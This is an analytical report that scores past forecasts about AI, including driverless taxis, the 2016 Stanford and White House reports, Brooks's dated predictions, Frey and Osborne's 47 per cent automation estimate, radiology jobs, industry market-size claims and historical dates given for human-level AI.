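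This falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/λ, or 270 million miles. A company would need to drive that far without a death to say with 95 per cent confidence that its cars were no more deadly than human drivers. Google had driven 1.5 million miles by 2016, less than 1 per cent of that distance, and Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles only in 2025. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so companies can learn from them sooner, and Waymo has reported far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on the same kinds of road.

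Rare situations cause the other difficulty. Stanford Magazine's *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars* quotes the view that "the last 10 percent is pretty hard". Brooks met such a situation outside his house in November 2025, when a delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past the side of a lorry on a steep, narrow street. An empty Waymo came downhill and started to squeeze past three times, and each time Brooks stopped it by walking towards it. Eventually it turned round and left, he thinks after a remote employee had directed it.

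Many driverless cars can also need human help at the same time. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a person to confirm that it is safe to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

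This help also costs money. Companies don't publish how often their cars need it, but Brooks reports a common belief that they need it every few miles. Waymo pays people about $20 a time through an app for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Every remote operator weakens the original business case, which was that a taxi without a driver would be much cheaper to run.

These problems do not mean that driverless taxis will fail. In late 2023 General Motors suspended its service, Cruise, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the road. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as feeling vindicated when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, and quoted Brooks's warning that there might be another AI winter. Waymo, however, then entered two more cities and gave millions of rides. Brooks argues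 that people confuse the speeds at which researchers have ideas, hype grows, companies deploy a technology on a large scale, and the technology changes the economy. The announcements of 2012 to 2018 implied that companies could build a transport business as quickly as cars had improved in the DARPA races.

### Stanford's picture of 2030

In the preface to the 2016 report, the standing committee that oversees the Stanford study hoped the report would be useful for its failures as well as its successes. But the panel that wrote the next report, in 2021, did not score the 2016 predictions. In *Annotations on the 2016 Report*, Littman, Ajunwa and Berger (2021) compare the themes of the two reports and observe that many harms the first panel had treated as possibilities were no longer hypothetical.

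The verdicts below are therefore this report's own. Most of the panel's claims are not due until 2030, so for those the table gives only the direction of developments so far.

| Field | Claim | Due | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Self-driving cars widely adopted | 2020 | A few small services and trials that year | Not met |
| Transport | Self-driving vehicles make traffic jams and parking problems obsolete | 2030 | No sign of it | Not due; far behind |
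| Transport | Flying quadcopters will not be a common way to travel | 2030 | Air taxis barely exist | Not due; holding |
| Home robots | Robot arms become useful at home | "Perhaps around 2025" | Trials and early orders, often with a remote operator | Not met, though worded as a possibility |
| Home robots | Robots stay limited to narrow jobs | 2030 | Vacuum cleaners are still the main product | Not due; holding |
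| Health care | Software sorts medical images by urgency or gives a second check | 2030 | In regular use in many hospitals | Met by its date |
| Health care | No fully automated radiology | 2030 | One European product reports healthy chest X-rays unaided | Not due; mostly holding |
| Health care | Genome sequencing becomes routine for every patient | 2030 | Still reserved for particular illnesses | Not due; behind |
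| Education | Tutoring software spreads widely in classrooms and homes | 2030 | Chatbots, from 2022 | Met by its date |
| Education | Computers do not fully replace teachers | 2030 | They have not | Not due; holding |
| Education | Virtual reality lessons in all subjects | 2030 | Occasional use | Not due; behind |

The panel took its 2020 date from a Business Insider forecast of 10 million self-driving cars. Business Insider's definition was loose and included cars that steer and brake with limited help from the driver. By that definition, the number may not have been far off. But the panel also discussed people working during their commute and giving up car ownership, which only make sense if nobody has to watch the road.

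The panel was much more cautious about home robots than about driverless cars. It said that early hopes for home robots had not been met, because real houses have steps and stairs and there were few jobs that people would pay a robot to do. The transport chapter described "speedy and surprising progress" from 2004 to 2012, when driverless cars went from the desert to city streets. Each chapter largely assumed that the recent trend in its subject would continue. This gave a good forecast for robot vacuum cleaners but a poor one for cars, because the next stage of their development required a different kind of work.

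The panel forecast that AI would help millions of people with their health only if doctors and patients trusted it and regulators and companies removed various obstacles. The panel reasoned well about medical images. It pointed out that radiologists need software to judge whether a slightly darker smudge in the liver might be cancer, not to tell a liver from a kidney. It also correctly expected hospitals' millions of stored scans, each with a written report, to become training data.

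### The White House and general AI

A month later, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) set out the views of officials from across the US government but gave few dates.

| Claim | Due | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines match or beat people at more and more tasks | None | They have, in language, mathematics and programming | Met, though without a date |
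| AI plays a growing part in cyber attack and defence | None | In a 2025 DARPA contest, programs found 54 planted software flaws and repaired 43 | Met, though without a date |
| Driverless cars save many lives | "In the long run" | Too few on the road | Too vague to judge |
| No machine with broad intelligence equal to a person's | Until 2036 | Ten years remain | Not due |

The council defined general AI as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Its members agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts that such a system was at least decades away, and it was described in the covering letter as "very unlikely" within 20 years. They acknowledged in a note that experts' predictions ranged from 2030 to centuries ahead. They concluded that worries about super-intelligent machines should have little influence on current policy,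 since sensible policies would be almost the same whether or not those worries were justified.

The forecast date has not arrived, but the reasoning behind it can already be checked. The council argued that each kind of narrow AI, such as translation or game-playing, needed its own methods, and that decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little progress. The Stanford panel likewise thought that each application needed years of specialised research. Within seven years this reasoning was out of date. A single language model, trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, could translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. Such a model may still fall short of a person at other tasks, so the forecast could turn out right, but one of the main reasons for it no longer holds.

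The officials were also trying to avoid the overoptimism of earlier forecasts. They recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the best chess players within ten years, but it took forty, and that early forecasts about translation had been "wildly optimistic". Past overoptimism is a good reason to expect more of it, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular new method will work, such as the neural networks Google was adopting for its translation service that autumn.

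Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked the council's remark that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought a better comparison was with the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain, and he suspected that the officials were knowingly understating the case to avoid alarming the public. His comparison is extravagant even on current evidence, but the comparison with mobile computing looked too modest by 2026, when AI was proving new theorems.

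### Machines that write

Neither report predicted the most visible use of AI in the following decade, though the Stanford panel came close several times in its chapters on daily life. It reported that researchers were moving towards systems that could hold a dialogue instead of reacting to set requests, and it expected conversation with robots and entertainment systems to become "progressively more human-like". It wanted medical assistants that could talk freely with doctors, and it mentioned software that composes music and software that draws a three-dimensional scene from a written description.

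But the panel did not forecast a program that writes. In education, it described software that helps mark essays or generates test questions, but did not mention pupils using software to write their essays. It thought people would probably concentrate on what machines do less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression". It also expected some older forms of AI to return as researchers ran into the limits of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

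In their survey of the field, White House officials mentioned language mainly in connection with translation, question-answering and the assistant Siri. They described translation software as only recently usable and by no means fluent.

This was a large omission, but not a careless one. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, first appeared in a paper by Google researchers in June 2017, nine months after the Stanford report, so no one could have been expected to name it. Still, the panel already expected programs to converse, and it could have considered that they might soon be good enough to draft a letter. Littman and colleagues point out that the first panel also deliberately left out military uses, as beyond its scope.

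### A sceptic's dates

Rodney Brooks, a member of the Stanford panel, published his own list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, sixteen months after the panel's report. The predictions ran to 2050, and he promised to score them every year. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, explains that he was reacting to hype that had led people to expect that truck-driving jobs would soon disappear and roads would soon be safe.

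He mostly wrote "no earlier than" a given year, and sometimes added "by" a later one. The verdicts below are separate from his own and are as of January 2026.

| Prediction | Date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with pick-up and drop-off anywhere in an area | Not before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, 2024 | Happened sooner than claimed, by eight years |
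| Limited driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Five cities | Not due; holding |
| Lanes where driverless cars communicate and travel close together at high speed | Not before 2024 | None | Met by its date |
| Electric cars reach 30 per cent of US sales | Not before 2027 | 10.5 per cent in the best quarter | Not due; holding |
| Robot delivers a parcel from the van to inside the front door, in a laboratory | Not before 2025 | Not shown | Met by its date |
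| The next big thing in AI after deep learning | 2023–27 | Language models, 2023 | Partly met |
| Chatbot with long-term memory that avoids repetitive patterns, in public use | 2025 | Chatbots that recall earlier conversations | Met by its date |

Brooks does not fully concede the first row. He puts Waymo in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but have people helping behind the scenes. He also complains that the cars choose where to pick him up and rarely stop right at his door. His objection has some force, because he had meant a car that needed no person at all. But his 2018 note described the service as what Uber and taxis already offered, and most passengers in San Francisco would say that Waymo offers it too.

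He judges his chatbot prediction more harshly, marking it as too optimistic. He thinks a chatbot needs continuous learning and something like episodic memory to have real long-term context, which is a stricter standard than the one he wrote down.

Brooks grades himself more generously on the "next big thing". He takes credit for saying, correctly, that it would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that the key paper already existed. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models. But he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models are very large deep-learning networks, as he explains elsewhere in the scorecard. He also expected the popular press to be announcing the end of the deep-learning era by 2020, which was a poor guide to what came next.

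Brooks's method makes it easier to achieve a good record. A forecaster who says "not before 2030" is right every year that the event doesn't happen, and a person who wrote "not before 2100" beside every item would have only one clear miss in the first four rows of the table. Brooks did better because he chose dates near enough to be wrong and sometimes also gave a latest year. His forecast for electric cars was poor, though. Enthusiasts called his 2027 date pessimistic, but he now calls it far too optimistic, which is the error people least expect from a sceptic.

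His cautious predictions were most accurate for machines that have to handle objects or cope with stairs. In January 2026 he still could not name a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home with even a single step. The date he missed by eight years was for a service whose owner launched it before solving every rare situation and hired people to handle the rest.

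## Jobs and market forecasts of the 2010s

Brooks was reacting to people who expected truck drivers to lose their jobs soon, many of whom could quote a figure. In September 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford University, estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Newspapers and governments repeated the figure for years, usually as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear, but Frey and Osborne's claim was narrower and harder to check.

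### How two researchers reached 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started from O*NET, a US government database that describes what people in each occupation do. At an Oxford workshop with machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations that they felt confident judging. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought the best computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming enough data was available, and a 0 otherwise. They gave 37 of the 70 a 1.

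They still needed scores for 632 other occupations. They argued that computers would struggle for another decade or two with handling irregular objects in untidy places, with creativity and with social intelligence. Nine O*NET ratings represented these obstacles, including finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. This turned each occupation into a list of nine numbers, x. The model learned from the 70 labels to give any such list a score f(x), and converted the score into a probability of automation:

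P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a score of 2 gives 88 per cent. In ordinary logistic regression, the score, f, is a weighted sum of the nine ratings. Frey and Osborne used a more flexible method, a Gaussian process, which lets f take almost any smooth shape, so that occupations with similar ratings get similar scores. They called a probability of 70 per cent or more "high risk". These occupations had 47 per cent of the jobs in 2010, or about 65 million.

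They tested the model by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this 100 times. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the model gave the first a higher score about 89 per cent of the time. This showed that the labels followed a pattern in the ratings, but not that the labels were right, which nobody could check in 2013. If the people at the workshop expected too much of computers, the model's estimates for the other 632 occupations would have been too high as well.

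In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) suspect that this happened. The workshop labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although O*NET lists interviewing staff and giving advice among their tasks. Coelli and Borland also point out that assuming the data is available leaves out a large part of many jobs, since skilled workers spend much of their time finding things out. In a paper for the OECD, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used survey data on what individual workers did, instead of one description for everyone with the same job title. They estimated that 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

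Frey and Osborne also gave no firm date for the 47 per cent, writing that computers could take over these jobs in "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, and they left out wages, regulation and public resistance. Elsewhere they were more definite, saying that legal writing and truck driving would soon be automated, so readers had some reason to take the paper as a forecast.

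### Did the high-risk jobs shrink?

The scores describe what computers could do, so total employment is a poor test of them. A fairer test is whether jobs with high scores did worse than jobs with low scores. Coelli and Borland ran this test on American data for 2013 to 2018, comparing the scores with a simpler baseline that economists already used, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual. After they accounted for this baseline, the scores did not help explain which occupations had grown or shrunk.

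ITIF's *Oops* (2022), a short article from a think tank that favours automation, reports a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its job losses from 2013 to 2021. Squaring that figure suggests that the scores account for about 7 per cent of the variation in job losses between occupations. Employment grew by 16.4 per cent among insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest risk scores, and fell by 8.9 per cent among recreational therapists, who had the lowest. The article overstates Frey and Osborne's claim by saying they predicted that the jobs would be eliminated.

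The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* found that employment in 21 countries grew by 6 per cent in high-risk jobs and 18 per cent in low-risk jobs over roughly the decade from 2012. Total employment rose in every country. The slower growth in high-risk jobs is the best evidence that risk scores identify jobs with weaker prospects, though the study does not separate the effect of automation from other causes.

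*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), the most recent test, measured how American employment in 70 occupations changed between 2019 and 2024, the period in which language models arrived. On average, high-risk occupations shrank by 3 per cent and moderate-risk ones by 6 per cent, while low-risk ones did better. These averages weight every occupation equally, regardless of size. Fashion models, who had a risk score of 98 per cent, more than doubled in number. Without them, high-risk occupations would also have shrunk by about 6 per cent on average.

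Broady and colleagues also used a newer score, based on what people asked Microsoft's Copilot assistant to do in 2024. From 2019 to 2024, employment grew by about 4 per cent in the occupations where Copilot was most useful and fell by about 1 per cent in those where it was least useful. Most of the growth came before 2023, so this is a weak test of how language models affect jobs.

Telemarketers fit the original forecast most closely. They scored 99 per cent, and their number fell by 51 per cent between 2008 and 2018 and by another 51 per cent between 2019 and 2024. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes most of the earlier fall to caller ID and "do not call" registers, so the forecast was probably wrong about the reason.

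In the Bureau's 2022 article, Michael Handel tracked 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had used as examples of jobs in danger, from truck drivers to lawyers. Employment in them grew by 7.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018, close to the 7.8 per cent the Bureau had forecast and faster than the 6.6 per cent for all jobs. The Bureau's forecasts for individual occupations were much less accurate. It expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 3 per cent, but their number fell by 41 per cent, which the Bureau attributes mostly to work moving abroad.

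The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects small changes in employment. *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) projects that total employment will grow from 170.0 to 175.2 million. The Bureau expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 3.9 per cent and sales jobs by 2.0 per cent over the same decade. That period ends a year after Frey and Osborne's "decade or two".

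### The authors look back

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne reassessed their earlier paper. They had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low risk because those jobs needed creativity or social skill. They now thought computers might do many social tasks that people can do remotely, and creative work that recombines existing ideas. They still thought work needing complex perception and handling was fairly safe.

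"The Future of Employment" (2013), by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, got the order of automation wrong. It predicted a wave of automation in transport, office support and factories, then a slowdown, with creative and social work last. Instead, language models learned to write essays and code first. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 made the same mistake. The paper gave industrial truck operators, most of whom drive forklifts, a risk score of 93 per cent, but their number grew by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2024.

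The reassessment also makes new forecasts, including that telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators will vanish, though it gives no date. It argues that the supply of training text cannot grow much, so the limit of what language models can do "may not be too far from current models", but three years later such models were proving new theorems.

### Radiology: the task and the job

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Google, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. At least one paper in a leading radiology journal also suggested that the specialty might not exist in a few years.

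Hinton was partly right about the task of reading scans. Many papers have since reported software that reads particular kinds of image at least as well as specialists. Lång and colleagues (2023) tested one such program in a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial with 80,000 women. Radiologists using it found about as many cancers as those working without it, with 44 per cent less reading.

He was wrong about radiologists' jobs. The number of radiologists treating patients rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019, according to American Medical Association counts published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Deena Mousa (2025) reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was 48 per cent higher than in 2015. The *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large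 American hospital group that uses a lot of AI, had 55 per cent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016.

The arithmetic shows how both things can be true. Suppose radiologists spend a share s of their time on one task, and software saves a fraction f of that time. If V is the number of scans, the number of radiologists needed is proportional to

V × (1 − s × f)

Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) timed radiologists at hospitals in Vancouver and found that they spent about 36 per cent of their working time reading images. They spent the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and performing procedures. If software halved the reading time, hospitals would need 18 per cent fewer radiologists for the same number of scans, but just as many as before if the number of scans grew by 22 per cent. Even if software did all the reading, 56 per cent more scans would require as many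 radiologists as before.

The number of scans grows because populations age and because doctors order more scans when results are faster and cheaper. Software also tends to answer one question about one kind of image, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung, while a radiologist has to notice any abnormality in the image. Someone also has to take legal responsibility for the report. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

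Frey and Osborne's method did better here. It gave physicians and surgeons an automation risk below 1 per cent, because it assessed the whole job and not just one part. Interpreters are a similar case to radiologists. Machine translation improved greatly between 2008 and 2018, yet the number of interpreters and translators in the US grew by 49 per cent, more than twice as fast as the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected.

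None of this makes a job permanently safe. In the formula, employment falls if f keeps rising across most of the tasks while demand stops growing. Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighters. Electric street lamps at first made their work easier, because each lamp had its own switch. Then engineers began to control the lamps from substations, which left lamplighters with little to do.

### What the experts told Pew and the World Economic Forum

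In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked 1,896 experts whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. Of these, 48 per cent said yes and 52 per cent said no. The US had 161 million jobs in 2018 and 170 million in 2024, so the 52 per cent were very probably right. Nobody counts the jobs that a technology creates, but a large net loss would probably show in those totals. If the 48 per cent were treated as the probability of a net loss, its Brier score would be 0.23, hardly better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

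The experts agreed much more about the technology. Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) reports that the vast majority expected AI and robotics to "permeate wide segments of daily life by 2025", affecting health care, transport, customer service and home maintenance. That came true for software, and by July 2025 a tenth of the world's population had used ChatGPT, but robots still did little home maintenance.

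The World Economic Forum asked more specific questions. For *Deep Shift* (2015), it asked 816 executives and experts from the information and communications industry when they expected 21 "tipping points" to arrive. These are some of the points, with the share of respondents who expected each by 2025.

| Tipping point | Expected by 2025 | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 91% | A niche product |
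| 1 trillion sensors connected to the internet | 89% | About 20 billion connected devices, so each would need 50 sensors |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 79% | About 74% online |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78% | A few thousand out of some 290 million |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75% | AI helps, but human auditors do the audits |
| 10% of world GDP stored on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind bitcoin | 58% | All cryptocurrencies together worth about 3% |
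| An AI machine sits on a company's board | 45% | Kazakhstan's state investment fund gave one a vote in October 2025 |

Thirteen of the 21 points required a large number or share of people or things to change, and none of them happened, although an average of 79 per cent of respondents had expected each one. The other eight required only that something happen once. Two of these have not happened, as no implantable mobile phone is on sale and no 3D-printed liver has been transplanted. The remaining six have happened, on a loose reading. Some were already true at the time of the survey. For example, the Forum asked when the first city with more than 50,000 people and no traffic lights would appear, but Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, already fitted that description.

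Treating a share of respondents as a probability, which it strictly is not, gives a rough score. The thirteen adoption claims have a Brier score of 0.64, where lower is better. If all six doubtful claims count as true, the score for the whole list is 0.48, still nearly twice the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent for every claim would get. The respondents knew their industry well and were right that these products were technically possible, but they misjudged how many people would want them and how quickly.

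For *The Future of Jobs* (2016), the World Economic Forum surveyed personnel chiefs at 371 large companies and concluded that 15 major economies could lose 7.1 million jobs and gain 2 million between 2015 and 2020, a net loss of 5.1 million. Two-thirds of the losses would be in office and administrative work. The net loss was under 0.3 per cent of the about 1.86 billion workers in those economies, though headlines treated it as enormous.

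Nobody can score the forecast of total job losses, because the pandemic destroyed far more jobs in 2020. The International Labour Organization estimated that world employment fell by 114 million that year. Before the pandemic, there was little sign of the expected drop in office work in the largest economy, the US, which had about 21.8 million office and administrative workers in both 2015 and 2018.

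### Trillions by 2025

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, published *Disruptive technologies* (Manyika, Chui and colleagues, 2013), which estimates what each of twelve technologies could be worth per year in 2025. One was the "automation of knowledge work", meaning software that could deal with "unstructured commands and subtle judgments". That description fits language models remarkably well, though it was published nine years before ChatGPT was released.

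McKinsey's team put the software's value at $5.2 to $6.7 trillion a year and said it could do the work of 110 to 140 million full-time employees. That is $47,000 to $48,000 per employee, so the estimate is roughly the total wages for the work that software might take over. The estimate includes the benefit to consumers, which GDP mostly leaves out.

Two outside estimates suggest that the figure was far too high. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) estimated that generative AI was worth $97 billion more to American consumers in 2024 than they paid for it. Even if consumers in the rest of the world gained three times as much, the total would be under a tenth of McKinsey's lower figure. Jason Furman (November 2026), an economist who advised President Obama, calculates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with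 the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from spending on AI, most of it on imports, and he calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

McKinsey also forecast that driverless and nearly driverless vehicles would be worth $0.2 to $1.9 trillion a year by 2025. At about $20 a ride, Waymo's 14 million paid rides in 2025 would have brought in around $280 million. Driver assistance in ordinary cars adds to that, but it would have to be worth several hundred times as much to reach the lower figure.

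Gartner, which sells research to technology buyers and vendors, announced in December 2017 that AI would create 2.3 million jobs in 2020 and eliminate 1.8 million. No statistical office records why a job exists, so neither number can be checked. The predicted net gain of half a million was about one job in 7,000 worldwide.

### Missing office jobs in 2026

The strongest recent evidence that AI might be reducing employment comes from a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Companies stopped hiring rather than laying people off in large numbers.

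The report suggests AI as a possible cause, but the timing makes that uncertain. The fall began five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies were making serious use of it. American interest rates had been rising for a year, and many technology and finance companies had hired heavily in 2021 and 2022. The size of the gap also depends on the assumed trend. A forecaster who thinks office hiring was unusually strong before the pandemic would find fewer jobs missing. However, a company that uses AI to do more with the same staff would probably cut back on hiring before it dismissed anyone, which matches the data.

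Figures on use fit a moderate effect better than a large one. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that in the third quarter 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent daily. In McKinsey's own survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. But technology can affect hiring before it affects profits, for instance if managers hire fewer people because of what they expect it to do.

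Even if AI caused the whole gap of 1.5 million jobs, that would be about one job for every 43 that Frey and Osborne put at high risk. My guess is that AI has caused less than half of the gap so far, and a growing share of each year's new shortfall.

### The verdicts

The verdicts below are separate from the published tests.

| Kind | Claim | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Frey and Osborne: computers could do 47% of US jobs | "Perhaps a decade or two", so 2023–33 | Nobody can measure the share; few of the jobs have gone | Too vague to judge |
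| Jobs | 48% of Pew's experts: more jobs displaced than created | 2025 | Employment grew | Not met |
| Adoption | Most of Pew's experts: AI and robots spread through daily life | 2025 | Software did, robots did not | Partly met |
| Information tasks | Hinton: deep learning beats radiologists at reading scans | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | True for some kinds of image | Partly met |
| Jobs | Hinton: no need to train more radiologists | The same | Record number of training places in 2025 | Not met |
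| Adoption | World Economic Forum: 13 adoption thresholds | 2025 | None reached | Not met |
| Jobs | World Economic Forum: net loss of 5.1 million jobs | 2020 | The pandemic hid any effect | Too vague to judge |
| Market size | McKinsey: automated knowledge work worth at least $5.2 trillion a year | 2025 | Probably under a tenth of that | Not met, though worded as potential |
| Jobs | Gartner: AI creates 2.3 million jobs and eliminates 1.8 million | 2020 | Nobody counts either | Too vague to judge |

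### Who gains from a large number

Large forecasts are useful to the people who publish them. McKinsey advises companies on how to respond to new technology, Gartner sells them research on what to buy, and the Forum's respondents worked in the industry whose products they were predicting. In the 1980s, the head of the largest American robot maker likewise gave the highest forecast of robot numbers, though a panel of experts gave the same figure.

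The errors lean in the direction such interests would suggest. All thirteen of the Forum's adoption claims were too optimistic, and so was McKinsey's estimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which sells no technology, made errors in both directions. It expected the number of surgeons to grow by 17 per cent between 2008 and 2018, but the number fell by 30 per cent. It expected the number of warehouse and freight labourers to fall slightly, but the number grew by 27 per cent.

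But Frey, Osborne and nearly half of Pew's experts also expected too much, and most of them had nothing to sell. Coelli and Borland suggest a simpler explanation, that specialists in any field tend to overrate its effects, as surgeons do with their operations. The Bureau also had an easier task, because it mostly extended existing trends. There are too few forecasts here to tell whether commercial motives or ordinary enthusiasm led to the overestimates.

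The commercial motive is easier to see in what the consultants chose to forecast. "Potential value" has no agreed measure and leaves out costs, and nobody keeps a register of jobs that AI created. A forecast of trillions in value for the whole economy can't be checked against published accounts the way an AI company's forecast of its own revenue eventually can.

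## Dates given for human-level AI since 1972

Nobody can check a forecast of human-level AI until such a machine exists or the forecast date passes. In December 2026 no machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, since robots still could not fold clothes as well and as fast as a shop assistant. All forecasts that gave an earlier date were therefore wrong, and nobody can yet test those that gave a later one.

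### What computer scientists expected in 1972

The oldest known survey on the question dates from 1972. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported how long 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field thought it would take to build computers with the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser's figures, 27 per cent said 20 years or less, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. AI Impacts notes in *Michie Survey* that the article gives little detail about the method and that Michie may not have run the poll himself.

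The 27 per cent whose deadline was 1992 were wrong by at least 34 years, and the 32 per cent whose deadline was 2022 were wrong by at least four. The 42 per cent could still be right. When Grace examined the same answers in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), almost three quarters of them could still have been right.

The verdict on the 32 per cent is less certain than the verdict on the 27 per cent. The form apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so some people may have ticked 50 to mean "about half a century". Under the 30 per cent rule that Fye's team used, a 50-year forecast made in 1972 would count as right for any arrival between 2007 and 2037. The question also did not include a test of adult intelligence, so someone who thinks that the language models of 2023 qualify could say that this group missed by about a year.

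### The famous early dates

Michie's respondents were more cautious than the researchers people usually quote. Muehlhauser went back to the original sources and concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1967, for example, Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he predicted that in 1978 a machine would set off explosive progress in science, and by 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human mind around 1994, 24 years away, give or take ten.

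Other famous predictions are weaker evidence. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the same passage he said people would keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so he may not have meant a machine that would outdo people at everything. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was careless, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

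Sceptics had less reason to publish a date. At a 1961 discussion, Minsky bet that a computer of the time, properly programmed, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "Will I live so long?" Most early papers on AI gave no forecast, so a collection of published dates over-represents people who thought human-level AI was close.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser examined a search for individual forecasts that found only three made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. This supports Muehlhauser's view that the excitement of the 1980s was about expert systems, since a boom in hopes for human-level AI would probably have produced more forecasts.

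### Ninety-five published predictions

The best-known study of such dates is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance. If a forecaster had given a date only for AI below or above human level, he used that date unchanged. He also had to decide whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date.

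Experts placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of their 62 predictions (34 per cent), and journalists, writers and other non-experts did so in 13 of their 33 (39 per cent). Experts' dates often differed from one another by fifty years. The 15 predictions that had already failed had been made a similar range of years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had no visible benefit, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

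They had reasons to expect this. People become good at judging things when they make the same kind of judgement repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but nobody who dates human-level AI gets that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish work that needs only effort and money, which managers can schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was proving the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when they wrote in 2012. The mathematician Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, in November 2026.

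They found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Among 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the expected death.

### Is it always twenty years away?

About a third of the experts' dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, more than in any other band. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* re-analyses a later version of the collection and gives a median of 30 years between a prediction and its date. AI Impacts considers the evidence that forecasters favour a fixed distance to be weak.

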